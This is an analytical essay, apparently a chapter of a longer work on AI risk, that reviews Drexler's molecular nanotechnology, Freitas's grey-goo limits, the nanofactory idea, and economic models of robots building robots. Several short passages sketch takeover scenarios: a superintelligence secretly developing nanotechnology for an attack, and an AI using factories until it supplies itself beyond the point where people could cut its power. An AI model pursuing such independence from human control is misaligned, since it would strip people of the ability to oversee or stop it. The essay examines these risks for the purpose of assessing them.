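Here *σ* is the displacement, *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*<sub>s</sub> is the stiffness of the arm. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature, roughly an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. An arm a hundred times less stiff wobbles by 0.2 nanometres, more than the distance between those atoms, so it would often put atoms in the wrong place. Drexler's designs therefore use diamond and similarly stiff solids, which he and his followers call "diamondoid".

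Small machines also cycle quickly, because at a fixed speed the time per stroke shrinks in proportion to the machine's size. At one centimetre per second, a tip crosses ten nanometres in a millionth of a second, while a factory arm needs 100 seconds to cross a metre. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, lists the book's resulting claims, including more than a million operations per second for each device and production systems that double themselves in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). He concludes that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, although real devices might be slower and weaker, and that only a handful of relevant experiments exist.

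Copying quickly is of little use to a replicator if the copies don't work. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) estimated that the simplest free-standing replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If its tools misplaced one atom in a million, each copy would have about 70 faults. The machine would need a much lower error rate, a way to find and fix faults, or a design that still worked with many of them.

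Drexler deliberately chose designs that were easy to analyse. His computers, for example, use sliding rods because he could calculate their behaviour more confidently than that of tiny electronic circuits. His performance estimates are therefore fairly cautious, assuming someone can build the parts.

### The Drexler–Smalley debate and the 2006 review

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, criticised the idea in *Scientific American* in September 2001. Rintamaki, who sides with Drexler, summarises Smalley's two objections. The "fat fingers" objection was that controlling a reaction means controlling about ten atoms at once, and there isn't room for that many manipulators. The "sticky fingers" objection was that the atoms would bond to the manipulator and not come off.

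Drexler replied that the tool didn't need a finger for every atom, since a tip ending in about three atoms could be enough. He added that experimenters had already placed individual atoms. The two men continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, where Smalley said that a tool able to control a reaction so closely would have to be very much like an enzyme. Enzymes generally work in water, which would rule out many of the materials Drexler wanted to use. Drexler answered that his factories would use mechanical positioning and not need enzymes.

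Drexler was right that Smalley had not shown mechanosynthesis to be impossible. Don Eigler arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell "IBM" in 1990, and in 2003 a group in Japan used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back. But xenon hardly bonds to anything, and the silicon experiment used one kind of atom on one crystal at 78 degrees above absolute zero. Smalley more broadly doubted that a small set of tools could build a large range of structures, and neither experiment comes close to resolving that doubt.

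The US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the government's nanotechnology programme for Congress, gave a more neutral assessment. Its committee chose to look beyond molecular self-assembly to systems that could manufacture complex products with molecular precision. It thought simple self-assembly unlikely to be enough for complex products, because the chance of an error grows with the number of parts. It found the error rates, speed and efficiency of the more ambitious systems difficult to predict reliably, and "did not learn of verifiable results of experimentation" that would support such predictions. It considered experiments appropriate for testing the models.

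Drexler has described the review as favourable, and other advocates have read it similarly. The Nanofactory Collaboration is a loose group of researchers led by Freitas and Ralph Merkle. Its website, *What is a Nanofactory?*, says the committee explicitly recommended pursuing and supporting experimental work. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* puts the recommendation in its headline, but also reports that the committee classed the theoretical studies as "visionary engineering analysis".

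These readings are selective but not false. The committee, unlike Smalley, took the idea seriously enough to want it tested. It did not say that the idea was impossible or that the machines would work, and an experiment that supplies "ground truth for abstract models" may show that the models are wrong.

### What experimenters have achieved

Experimenters have made little progress towards Drexler's machines since then. By 2007, the Nanofactory Collaboration had calculated 65 sequences of reactions that nine kinds of tool tip could use to build diamond, sheets of carbon and more tool tips. The individual steps are awkward. In one of the group's earlier simulations, a tool made of diamond cages and two germanium atoms lowers a pair of carbon atoms onto a diamond surface, where they bond readily. The tool then has to withdraw without them, but the pair tends strongly to come away with it. In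 one set of simulations, the tool failed four times out of five, though in a later, more detailed simulation it worked every time. The calculations also showed that two such tools would fuse if their loaded tips touched.

Only an experiment could show which simulation was right. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who was sceptical of Drexler's programme but thought it worth testing, received public funding for such experiments from 2008 to 2013. His team gave up on diamond after ten months because its surfaces are so hard to image at atomic scale that apparently only one group had ever done it. Without an image, nobody can tell whether an atom is in the right place. The team moved to silicon and used a microscope tip to operate an atomic-scale switch by mechanical force alone.

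This episode bears on the dispute about how much a superintelligence could work out by thinking. Researchers had spent years calculating the best tool tip without discovering that the surface would be too hard to see. A better theorist might have foreseen the problem, since it concerned microscopes rather than an unknown law of nature, but would still have needed a microscope that could see the surface.

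Rintamaki describes two more recent theoretical studies, from 2021 and 2023, of ways to move single atoms vertically, which a machine would have to do to build upwards. By his account, the remaining milestones are a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see, and nobody has reached any of them by mechanosynthesis. The field has had plans since 1992, and the Nanofactory Collaboration reports that the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing published another in 2025, a detailed pathway to a nanofactory. The Collaboration still lists the first controlled mechanosynthesis of diamond as a goal.

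The lack of results is weaker evidence against the idea than it looks, because few people have tried. The Collaboration estimated that its members together contributed time and equipment worth about $200,000 a year from 2001 to 2007, and about $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010. Rintamaki says almost all the money from the US nanotechnology programme went to the kind of small-scale chemistry Smalley favoured. A well-funded effort by very capable AI systems might get much further, but too little work has been done to tell whether it would run into a permanent obstacle.

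Chemists working in liquids have done better. One British team made a molecular arm, driven by changes in acidity, that picks up a cargo molecule at one site and puts it down at another. Other teams fold DNA into boxes and flasks a few tens of nanometres across. These devices are closer to biology than to Drexler's diamond machinery, and none of them can copy itself.

### Would a dry replicator work at all?

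Critics with a background in chemistry make a more basic objection to replicators that would live in the open and outcompete bacteria. A replicator has to extract energy and building materials from whatever it finds, which takes catalysts that bind a particular molecule, change shape and release it. Anything flexible enough to do that also shakes violently at room temperature, so a rigid arm cannot use it to put atoms in exact positions. Building diamond makes this harder because the ingredients are so reactive that they would attack the catalysts. These ingredients need a vacuum, while the rest of the machine needs liquid to stop its parts from sticking together. A microscopic vacuum chamber that kept taking in materials would leak. And since carbon is very hard to remove from diamond at low temperatures, it is unclear how a machine with a diamond shell could open to release its copies.

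The critics conclude that a workable design would end up with enzymes, water and something like a ribosome, which would make it essentially a bacterium. In their view, the mechanical arms would then add very little and would still have to be maintained.

Defenders reply that tool tips unlike enzymes still appear to place carbon atoms in published simulations. They also object that critics test changes to a cell one at a time and show that each fails, while an engineer would make several changes together. For example, a machine in a vacuum chamber could run on electricity, which can cross the chamber wall without letting gas in, so energy-carrying molecules would not need to pass through the wall. Some defenders accept that biology may be the best way to replicate, and suggest using engineered cells for growth and dry machinery for products that cells cannot make.

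The objections seem strong against a tiny diamond machine that must gather its own materials and energy. They are much weaker against a factory whose owner supplies the vacuum, power and purified ingredients, because most of the difficulty comes from fitting every function into one microscopic body. They also don't apply to engineered organisms, which can use water and enzymes as natural organisms do. The reply about simulated tool tips would be more convincing if an experiment had confirmed the simulations.

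### From one machine to a tonne

Suppose someone built a replicator with a mass of 10<sup>−15</sup> kilograms, about that of a small bacterium. One tonne is 10<sup>18</sup> times that mass. Since 2<sup>60</sup> is about 1.15 × 10<sup>18</sup>, the population would reach a tonne after 60 doublings. That takes 60 hours at one doubling an hour, or 60 days at one a day.

For most of that time the population is so small that it is hard to see. Its total mass is about one gram after 40 doublings and about one kilogram after 50. Someone who first noticed it at one kilogram would have ten doublings left before it reached a tonne.

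The same growth soon requires an enormous amount of energy. Freitas, following Drexler, assumes that building each kilogram of machinery releases about 100 megajoules of heat. The table shows the average power needed to complete the next doubling in an hour.

| Doublings | Total mass | Time at one an hour | Power for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 1 tonne | 2.5 days | 32 megawatts |
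| 80 | about 1.2 million tonnes | 3.3 days | 34 terawatts |
| 100 | about 1.3 trillion tonnes | 4.2 days | 200 times the sunlight reaching the Earth |

Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, put human energy use in 1998 at about 12 terawatts. A tonne of replicators that double every hour would need as much power as a small town, and twenty hours later the population would need nearly three times as much as humanity used in 1998. The doubling time would have to lengthen long before the hundredth doubling. If the replicators doubled once a day instead, each figure in the last column would be 24 times smaller, but this would postpone the problem by only four or five doublings.

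### Food and energy

Drexler noted in 1986 that replicators would run out of chemicals long before they outweighed the Earth. Freitas calculated how much they could multiply by consuming living things instead. He called this process "ecophagy", the eating of an ecosystem, better known as grey goo.

Self-replicating nanomachines could get little carbon or energy from ordinary rock, which is only about 0.03% carbon. Its natural radioactivity provides less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while Freitas says nanomachines typically need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre to do anything useful. Living matter is the one common material that supplies both carbon and energy. Freitas estimated the total mass of living matter at 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms, with enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms of diamond-like machines, which is by coincidence almost exactly the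 mass in the last row of the table.

The other ingredients could run short sooner. Some of Drexler's parts contain nearly 8% sulphur by weight, while a human body contains about 0.2%. A replicator made of such parts would have to process around 40 times its weight in living matter to get enough sulphur, and Freitas estimated that this could make copying up to 41 times slower. He expected designers to avoid most of the problem by choosing other elements, so a shortage of one element is a serious obstacle to a particular design but not to replicators in general.

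Self-replicating machines made from rock and powered by sunlight would not run out of material, but they would multiply slowly. Freitas calculated that if they covered all the land on Earth and converted sunlight with 30% efficiency, they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things. By then they would have turned the top centimetre of every continent into machinery, and people would presumably have noticed.

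### Waste heat and the 20-month figure

Heat sets a tighter limit. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) describes waste heat as an inevitable result of converting energy, and examines how steady exponential growth in energy use would affect a planet's habitability. Replicators would run into the same problem much faster than a civilisation. They could not work if they boiled the water or burned the living matter they were feeding on, and they would noticeably warm the planet well before then.

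Freitas's best-known result is that replicators would need about 20 months to consume the living world if they warmed it by only 4°C. He chose 4°C because he thought it was near the threshold for immediate detection by climate scientists. He wrote that a process slow enough to avoid easy detection by its heat would take "many years". People sometimes mistakenly quote the 20-month figure as the time this slower process would take.

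The calculation starts from the fact that a warmer planet radiates more energy into space. The extra heat the Earth can lose at temperature *T* is:

*P* = *Aεσ*<sub>SB</sub>*T*<sup>4</sup> − *P*<sub>sun</sub>

*A* is the Earth's surface area, *ε* is a measure of how well the surface radiates (Freitas used 0.97), *σ*<sub>SB</sub> is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and *P*<sub>sun</sub> is the power of incoming sunlight, 1.75 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts. With these values, the Earth radiates as much power as it receives at 281 kelvin. At 285 kelvin it can radiate another 10<sup>16</sup> watts, roughly 800 times human energy use in 1998. Converting 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms of living matter at 100 megajoules per kilogram releases 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. Dividing the energy by the power gives 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 19 months, so the arithmetic is correct.

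Freitas lists 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 19 months, as the minimum time for the last doubling alone. He says elsewhere that the whole heat-limited period lasts about twice as long as the last doubling, which would make it more than three years. But his table appears to count the heat from converting all living matter in the last doubling, even though that doubling would convert only half of it. Halving the heat brings the total back to 19 months.

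A larger problem is the source of the 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. Freitas calculated that burning every living thing would release only about 10<sup>23</sup> joules. The machines could get the rest from sunlight, but most of that sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, so using it adds little heat to the planet. If the extra heat cannot exceed what living matter contains, a process that warmed the planet by 4°C would last less than four months. The heat would still be a warning, but it would leave much less time to act.

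Four degrees is also an implausibly high threshold for detection, because it is more than twice the warming since the industrial revolution, which scientists measured without difficulty. If the replicators had to keep the extra warming to a tenth of a degree, the process would take more than 60 years using Freitas's energy figure, or about 13 years using the lower one. Freitas also estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter every year just to outpace plant regrowth. Slow consumption of the living world therefore seems unlikely to go unnoticed.

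A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Freitas on Gray Goo* thought that the 20-month scenario made no sense, because the replicators could not avoid detection in any case, and that a faster one was more plausible. In Freitas's faster example, the planet warms to 300 kelvin and the final stage takes about seven months, including the doubling that the 20-month figure leaves out. The heat limit takes effect when the machines make up only 0.001% of living matter, so there would be a strong signal while nearly everything was still alive.

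These results depend heavily on the assumption of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler has suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might need only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would make every heat-limited time a thousand times shorter. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, and noted that plants, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they capture. A replicator that had to digest wood, leaves and insects would probably waste energy. Still, the theoretical minimum is far below the value he assumed, so his times are estimates for a plausible machine, not physical limits.

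A more damaging criticism, in McCluskey's (2000) *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, was that Freitas calculated how long it would take to convert the living world into machines, but people would also die if the machines killed most of it and converted only a little. McCluskey imagined replicators that converted a tenth of the matter around them, which would let the destruction spread about ten times faster for the same heat. He thought the right limit was the minimum energy needed for the killing, which nobody had calculated. Freitas treated deliberate attacks separately and agreed that machines built mainly to destroy would be harder to stop.

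### Two days to darken the sky

Heat would give little warning of machines that use air as raw material and sunlight as power, because the planet would have absorbed that energy anyway. Freitas considered airborne replicators made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and calculated that they could block out the sun in about two days. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites this result and says that such machines could black out the sky in less than three days "while also consuming the entire biosphere".

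The second half of that description goes beyond Freitas's calculation. Once the machines form a complete layer, they shade one another, so their growth changes from exponential to linear. Freitas estimated that they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air, but he did not claim that they would consume the biosphere in that time. Losing all sunlight would be disastrous well before the carbon ran out.

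The two-day figure also does not include travel time. At a typical wind speed of ten metres per second, machines released in one place would take about 23 days to travel halfway round the world. They could darken the whole sky in two days only if they were released in many places at once. Freitas added that a replicator made of only those four elements would be very difficult to build, because even the most suitable of Drexler's parts contains more than 8% of other elements.

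Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Freitas overestimated how much radiation shielding such a machine would need, which made his design bulkier and slower than necessary. They consider his numbers a middling estimate, because some of his assumptions slow the process down and others speed it up. They say the true minimum time could be three hours or thirty days, but almost surely not three years. Within that range, people might have a month to prepare or no time to respond at all.

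### Whether warning would help

Freitas was optimistic about defence because destroying a complicated machine takes less energy than building one, defenders could make their equipment in advance, and a replicator has to use much of its resources to copy itself. He proposed countering airborne replicators with about 88,000 tonnes of microscopic robots carrying nets. The robots would be released from a million sites and could sweep the whole atmosphere in around 24 hours.

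The sky would go completely dark about three and a half hours after the machines blocked 1% of sunlight, a level that instruments in 2000 could detect. Freitas suggested that improved dust monitors might detect the machines at less than a hundred-millionth of their final mass. On his numbers, that would give about 14 hours of warning, still less than one sweep would take. Defenders who began before the sky was dark would therefore still be working afterward, but he expected that they could catch up because growth would no longer be exponential.

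The proposal also assumes that the defenders already have nanotechnology as good as the attacker's. This might be reasonable if many countries developed it together. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a superintelligence develops it first and in secret, so the defenders would have no fleet of robots with nets. Even if they detected the attack early, they would have only ordinary tools to fight it. McCluskey made a similar point about human attackers. AIDS, wildfires and military invasions have all done great damage after people detected them, and he saw no obvious reason to expect containment technology to improve faster than attack technology.

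### Factories that cannot live on their own

Drexler later thought that grey goo had distracted people from more important dangers. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. The useful product would be a nanofactory, a fixed machine containing many tiny production lines. Open Philanthropy similarly distinguished the small, mobile "assemblers" of Drexler's early work from atomically precise manufacturing in general.

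A nanofactory could not obtain its own raw materials or power. The Nanofactory Collaboration describes one that might fit on a desk and would need electricity, a cooling system and a supply of simple chemicals such as natural gas or acetylene. It could make the parts for another nanofactory, but somebody would have to provide all of those things for the second one too. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler used the word "autoproductive" for machines that lack some essential ability and so can copy themselves only with outside help.

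A desktop factory poses little danger of running wild by accident. To do so, it would have to move around, find food, digest many different materials and protect itself from the weather. Each of these is a hard engineering problem that its designers would have no reason to solve, and a fault is very unlikely to solve all of them at once. Freitas reached a similar conclusion in 2000, writing that replicators able to consume the living world were highly unlikely to arise solely by accident.

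It does much less to prevent deliberate harm. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone could use advanced nanotechnology to build a dangerous replicator, though they thought it would be very difficult and that few people would have a reason to try. They wanted governments to prohibit such machines. They were more worried about conventional weapons, which would be easier to make in a nanofactory and more likely to attract funding, and they saw the danger as mainly a matter for arms control.

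The argument doesn't rule out exponential growth either. If a factory could double its own capacity in three hours, as *Nanosystems* claims, an owner with enough gas, power and cooling could turn one factory into a thousand in 30 hours. An AI that controlled those factories could use them to make robots, mining equipment and power plants, and eventually supply itself. Until then, people could still shut off its gas or electricity.

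## Production data and economic models of robots building robots

Nobody has built a nanofactory, but factories already use robots to help make more robots. Researchers can count how many robots the world produces and study what limits that number, but these data come from an economy that still depends on human labour. Researchers can also use records of what industries buy and own to estimate how fast a production chain would grow if machines did all the work.

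### What factories made in 2025

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly production had grown since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
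| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, factories would be making about 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this very speculative. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Today's humanoids also can't do much useful work yet, so most buyers want them for research or marketing and don't need large numbers. The trend is still some evidence of future growth, since manufacturers have had little reason so far to automate their production lines and could probably make humanoids more cheaply if demand grew.

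Quadruped robots are a better guide because customers use them for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers charge more than 90% less for them than the American firm Boston Dynamics does, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600.

The slowest growth is in robotic arms, which do much of today's robotic manufacturing. Factories were already making close to hundreds of thousands of them a year in the 1990s. As with Fanuc's robots in the 1980s, no runaway growth followed, partly because an arm without sight or judgement needs a person to program every movement in advance, which is expensive. Better AI could remove that cost, so the history of arms is weaker evidence about a future in which machines can see and plan.

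### If everyone suddenly wanted robots

A robot that could do most manual work cheaply would have an enormous market. To estimate how fast production could grow to meet that demand, Denain and Rivière looked at past surges in demand, mostly from wars. American factories increased their output of fighter planes by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. For American tanks the factor rose from 2.57 to 4.47, and for Soviet tanks from 1.32 to 1.91. American and European production of artillery shells was hardly growing before the war in Ukraine, but grew by a factor of 1.7 a year after it began.

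In these cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times larger. A similar change would cut the doubling time to 5–8 months for quadrupeds and 10–16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

Two other cases in the same table fall outside that range. American production of synthetic rubber went from no growth to a factor of 4.65 a year, but building the industry still took four years and massive government funding. World production of FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, sped up by only about 1.2 times. These drones are the only robots in the table, so the low figure probably deserves more weight than Denain and Rivière give it. However, a robot able to replace manual workers would create far more demand than any of these wars did, though private companies would have to meet it without a wartime government's power to take over whole industries.

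Denain and Rivière imagined such a surge at the end of 2027, when they expect factories to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Growth at wartime rates would raise production to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

### Factories and gearboxes

Denain and Rivière got a lower figure when they looked at what manufacturers would have to build. Tesla took eight months from breaking ground in Shanghai to making trial cars, and a robot factory in China would take about six to nine months at best. In most Western countries, building one takes two years or more, although a company there could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

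Making ten million humanoids a year would require roughly 110 million square feet of factory space, about as much as 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. The world economy could easily supply that many workers. Most of the delay would come from construction and setting up the production lines.

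Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, for example, so a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. The main exception is precision reducers, the gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid usually contains 20 to 40 of them. Manufacturers make about three million planetary reducers and two million cycloidal reducers a year. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so current production of either type would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. That is about 30 times the 2025 output of humanoids, and it assumes that no other industry gets any reducers. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if many manufacturers copied it, each robot might need at least three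 times as many reducers.

This limit could rise quite quickly. Making reducers requires micrometre precision, rather than the nanometre precision computer chips need, and doesn't require a clean room. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

With both limits included, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. Making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and the robots would probably need simple hands. Even ten million a year would add only one robot for every 800 people. Drone production could reach 100 to 200 million a year, or perhaps 300 to 500 million.

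This range assumes that human engineers, managers and factory workers run everything. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside robots that build robots, which they expect to shorten the timetable after the first few waves of production, and they did not model a superintelligence directing the work. Both would probably speed up growth, so the range is best read as an estimate of what people could do with useful robots that don't yet build more robots.

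### Three stages of an industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note for the organisation Forethought, examines what might happen after that point. Davidson and Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for accelerating growth in which automated factories build more and better automated factories. They describe the note as rough and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

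They expect AI to automate office work before manual work, partly because companies have far more records of how people do office work. Physical industry would also grow more slowly than AI itself. A company can run millions of copies of a capable system as soon as it has been trained, but would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It watches each person's work through phones or other sensors and gives specific advice, while reorganising factories and coordinating large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better instructions could double each worker's output, better management could triple a firm's, and office workers moving to manual jobs could double the workforce. They round the combined increase down to about tenfold. The doubled workforce seems optimistic, because many former office workers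 would presumably look for other things to do. The increase would also happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. The AI would gain a lot of physical access during this stage, but would lose most of it if the workers stopped working.

The second stage begins as robots take over the manual work. The factories together would form a self-replicating system, like the network Drexler imagined in 1986, so no single robot needs to be able to copy itself. Growth then no longer depends on the size of the human workforce.

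Davidson and Hadshar expect nanotechnology to follow as the third stage because smaller objects are faster to build. They cite Drexler's books for the details, so the unresolved questions about whether anyone could build his machines also apply to this stage. But the first two stages don't depend on the third, and an economy of ordinary robots could grow very large without it.

### Two routes to a doubling time of about a year

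The most recent doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six years. Davidson and Hadshar made two calculations to estimate how quickly that number could double without human labour, assuming present-day machinery and an unlimited supply of cheap AI to control it.

The first compares what factories produce with what they own. If a factory worth a billion dollars adds a billion dollars of value a year, and all of that value takes the form of new factories, the stock doubles in about a year:

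*t* = *K*/*V*

Here *t* is the doubling time, *K* is the value of the buildings and equipment, and *V* is the value they add each year. The note gives *V* for American manufacturing in 2022 as $2.6 billion and *K* as $5.4 billion, but both should be in trillions. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series for manufacturing, which uses data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, shows $2.67 trillion of value added for that year. The manufacturing industries in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a commercial copy of the bureau's figures for fixed assets, add up to about $5.46 trillion. The error doesn't change the ratio of *K* to *V*, so *t* is still about two years.

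If growth compounds, this division slightly overstates the doubling time, which would be about 1.4 years if every new machine immediately started making others. But new machines take time to start work, and some of the output has to replace worn-out equipment. The calculation also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories, and it assumes that plants making food and medicines could make machine tools instead. Two years is a reasonable first guess, not a measured doubling time.

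Davidson and Hadshar then reduce the doubling time of about two years by a factor of two to four, because they expect very capable AI to run the factories better than people do. Their estimates for better workers and better firms implied a factor of six, but they thought that too aggressive given how hard it is to build factories quickly. This gives a doubling time of roughly a year or less. The official statistics support the two-year figure, and the further reduction is Davidson and Hadshar's judgement about what AI could add.

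The second calculation estimates how soon a robot could pay for its own replacement. A humanoid that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would cover its cost in five months. Davidson and Hadshar consider this too simple. They lengthen the time to between one and two years, partly because building robots requires factories as well as other robots, then shorten it because AI would replace the expensive human planning involved. Their estimate is again about a year or less, though they give this method less weight.

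*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a similar estimate. It assumes that a robot doing a manual job that pays $50,000 a year could return at least five times that salary to the employer, or $250,000 a year. A $100,000 robot would then pay for itself in less than six months, and outside investment could make the number of robots grow faster than their own earnings would allow.

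Payback times are good evidence that investors would want robots, but weaker evidence of how fast manufacturers could build them, because investors can't buy reducers that haven't been made yet. Payback times also depend on present wages. If a hundred million robots competed for the same jobs, each would earn much less than $240,000 a year.

The two calculations agree less closely than they seem to. One started at two years and the other at five months, and it took several rough adjustments to bring both to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar's main text says a doubling would take on the order of a year, but their appendix says it would take "a few years". One year is plausible, but it is near the fast end of that range.

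### What industries buy from one another

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), published in AI Frontiers, gives a more detailed calculation. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. Aluminium smelting, for instance, buys electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry needs. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict US steel demand in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

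Before he turned to self-copying machines, von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which a whole economy could expand by reinvesting its own output. In its simplest form, the problem is to find the largest *g* for which this equation has a solution:

*x* = *Ax* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists how much each industry produces. *A* contains the goods that industries use up per unit of output, including replacements for worn-out machines, and *B* contains the buildings and equipment they need per unit of output. All output that isn't used up goes into adding buildings and equipment, and *g* is the resulting growth rate.

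Suppose an economy makes only machinery, uses 40% of its output to run and repair itself, and needs a dollar of machinery to produce a dollar of output a year. If it reinvests the remaining 60%, it can grow by 60% a year and double in about 14 months. If people take half of that surplus for themselves, the economy doubles in 28 months.

Binder applied the method to 402 American industries, using tables for 2017, the most recent set at that level of detail. He treated robots and computer chips as additional goods that replace human labour. In his model, output doubled roughly once a year, or in well under two years when he included the time needed to build factories. Tables for other rich countries gave similar results. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would double in 20 months.

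Present-day economies grow far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out equipment. Building more factories is of little use when nobody is available to work in them. If machines could do the work, a much larger share of output could go into expansion.

This agrees with Forethought's estimate of about a year, but Binder gets there without assuming that AI manages factories any better than people do. That is possible partly because the economy in his model can expand machinery, materials and energy and leave out industries that don't contribute to growth, whereas Forethought's ratio is an average over everything American manufacturers make. The two estimates are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their comparison of capital and output, and both estimates rely on official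 American statistics. Their agreement is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it is much weaker evidence for the assumption they share, that machines could do all the work.

Binder is more cautious about the start of the transition. He also simulated it with a simpler, 71-sector version of the tables and found that total economic output would take several years to double, because there are few autonomous robots today and the machine tools needed to make more are in short supply. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. That is somewhat above Epoch's plausible range for humanoids, but Binder counts robots of all shapes and Epoch assumes that people are in charge. Factories might need more human workers during the boom, as in Forethought's first stage.

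The tables also group many products into each of their 402 industries, so a shortage of one part, such as precision reducers, would hardly appear in the results. Binder found that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the growth rate, because robots and chips make up a small share of output. But even a cheap part can stop production if making it requires human specialists. Drexler worried about computer chips for much the same reason.

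### From one million robots to one billion

Suppose a self-replicating system contains a million robots and has enough factories, mines and power plants to support them. It needs ten doublings to reach about a billion robots, which takes ten years at one doubling a year.

The robots would probably also get easier to make. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time production doubles. Davidson and Hadshar had no trustworthy figures for robots, so they looked at other sectors. Halving the cost has taken 1 to 2.5 doublings of production for hardware and 2 to 10 for energy industries. The figure is about three for the economy as a whole and 0.2 for computer chips, but both of these come from a study that measured research spending instead of units produced.

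They assume that the growth rate doubles if robots become twice as easy to make. If this happens after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, the next three take nine months, and the tenth takes about six weeks, for a total of about 5.4 years. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

| First doubling takes | Growth never speeds up | Rate doubles after every 5 doublings | After every 3 | After every 1 |
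|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 3.8 years | 2.7 years | 1 year |
| 1 year | 10 years | 7.5 years | 5.4 years | 2 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 15 years | 10.8 years | 4 years |

Davidson and Hadshar think the growth rate would double after one to five doublings. If the first doubling takes one year, the range is 2 to 7.5 years. If it takes two years, as the official statistics alone suggest, the range is 4 to 15 years.

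These times don't include the wait before the million robots exist. Under Epoch's assumptions, people might have made that many humanoids by around 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. Those robots would not yet be a self-replicating system, because people would still be making most of their parts.

### Whether machines can do manual work

All of these growth rates assume that AI can do manual work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often struggle with tasks people find easy, such as picking up a cup, but do well at tasks people find difficult. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies it to economic growth. In one example, the world's computing capacity for AI grows by about 22% a year. AI automates cognitive work after 11.5 years but physical work only after about 92 years, because physical work takes ten million times as much computation.

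The 92-year figure comes from illustrative numbers, so it is not a forecast. If computing capacity doubled every year, cognitive work would be automated after about three years and physical work after 27. The gap would still be more than two decades, during which AI would need people for physical work. But the example depends most on the factor of ten million, and nobody has measured how much computation a complete set of manual jobs requires.

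Binder argues that there would hardly be a gap. An AI that could do every remote job would need a good grasp of physical movement, because those jobs include mechanical engineering and animation. He also points out that people have used remotely controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with two-fingered hooks. These examples are good evidence that simple hardware can do skilled work when a competent mind controls it, but they don't show that an AI would have that competence. Experiments are needed to find out how well AI models control real robots.

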